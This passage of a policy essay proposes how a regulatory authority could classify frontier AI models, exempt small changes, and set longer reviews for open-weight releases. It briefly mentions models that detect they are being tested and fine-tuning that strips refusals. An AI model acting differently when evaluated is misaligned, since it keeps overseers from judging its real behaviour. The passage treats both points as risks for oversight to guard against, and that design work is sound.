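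The authority could decide which class a model belongs in by running a short set of tests and comparing the results with those of a model it has already accepted. If the tests give conflicting results, or the new model seems to detect that it is being tested, it should go into the higher class until evaluators understand why.

Many changes should need no new review, provided they stay within the margin that Buhl and colleagues would build into a safety case. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so besides limiting further training, the exemption should require the developer to rerun the main safety tests. A safety buffer would make such an exemption easier, because safeguards built for a somewhat stronger model can remain adequate after small gains in capability.

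Widening access to a model can matter as much as changing the model itself. Buhl and colleagues give wider access as an example of a change that the scope of a safety case has to address. A model that 200 vetted companies have used safely may be dangerous when anyone can use it, even if its weights are the same.

Models released with open weights need the longest review period. Evaluators have to test both the model as it is and what it could do after other people modify it, for instance by removing its refusals or training it further on virology. If this takes another 20 working days after the ordinary tests, the overlapping review grows from 56 calendar days to 84. A 90-day period would leave six days to spare, so any serious problem would require a clock stop or an extension.

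The longer wait would harm the public less than it seems to, because the developer could offer the model on its own servers as soon as the shorter review for hosted models was finished. The authority would then learn from any misuse before it decided whether to allow release of the weights. Researchers who need the weights themselves would still have to wait the full period, but the authority could let some of them work with the weights on secured computers in the meantime, where they could also help look for dangerous modifications.
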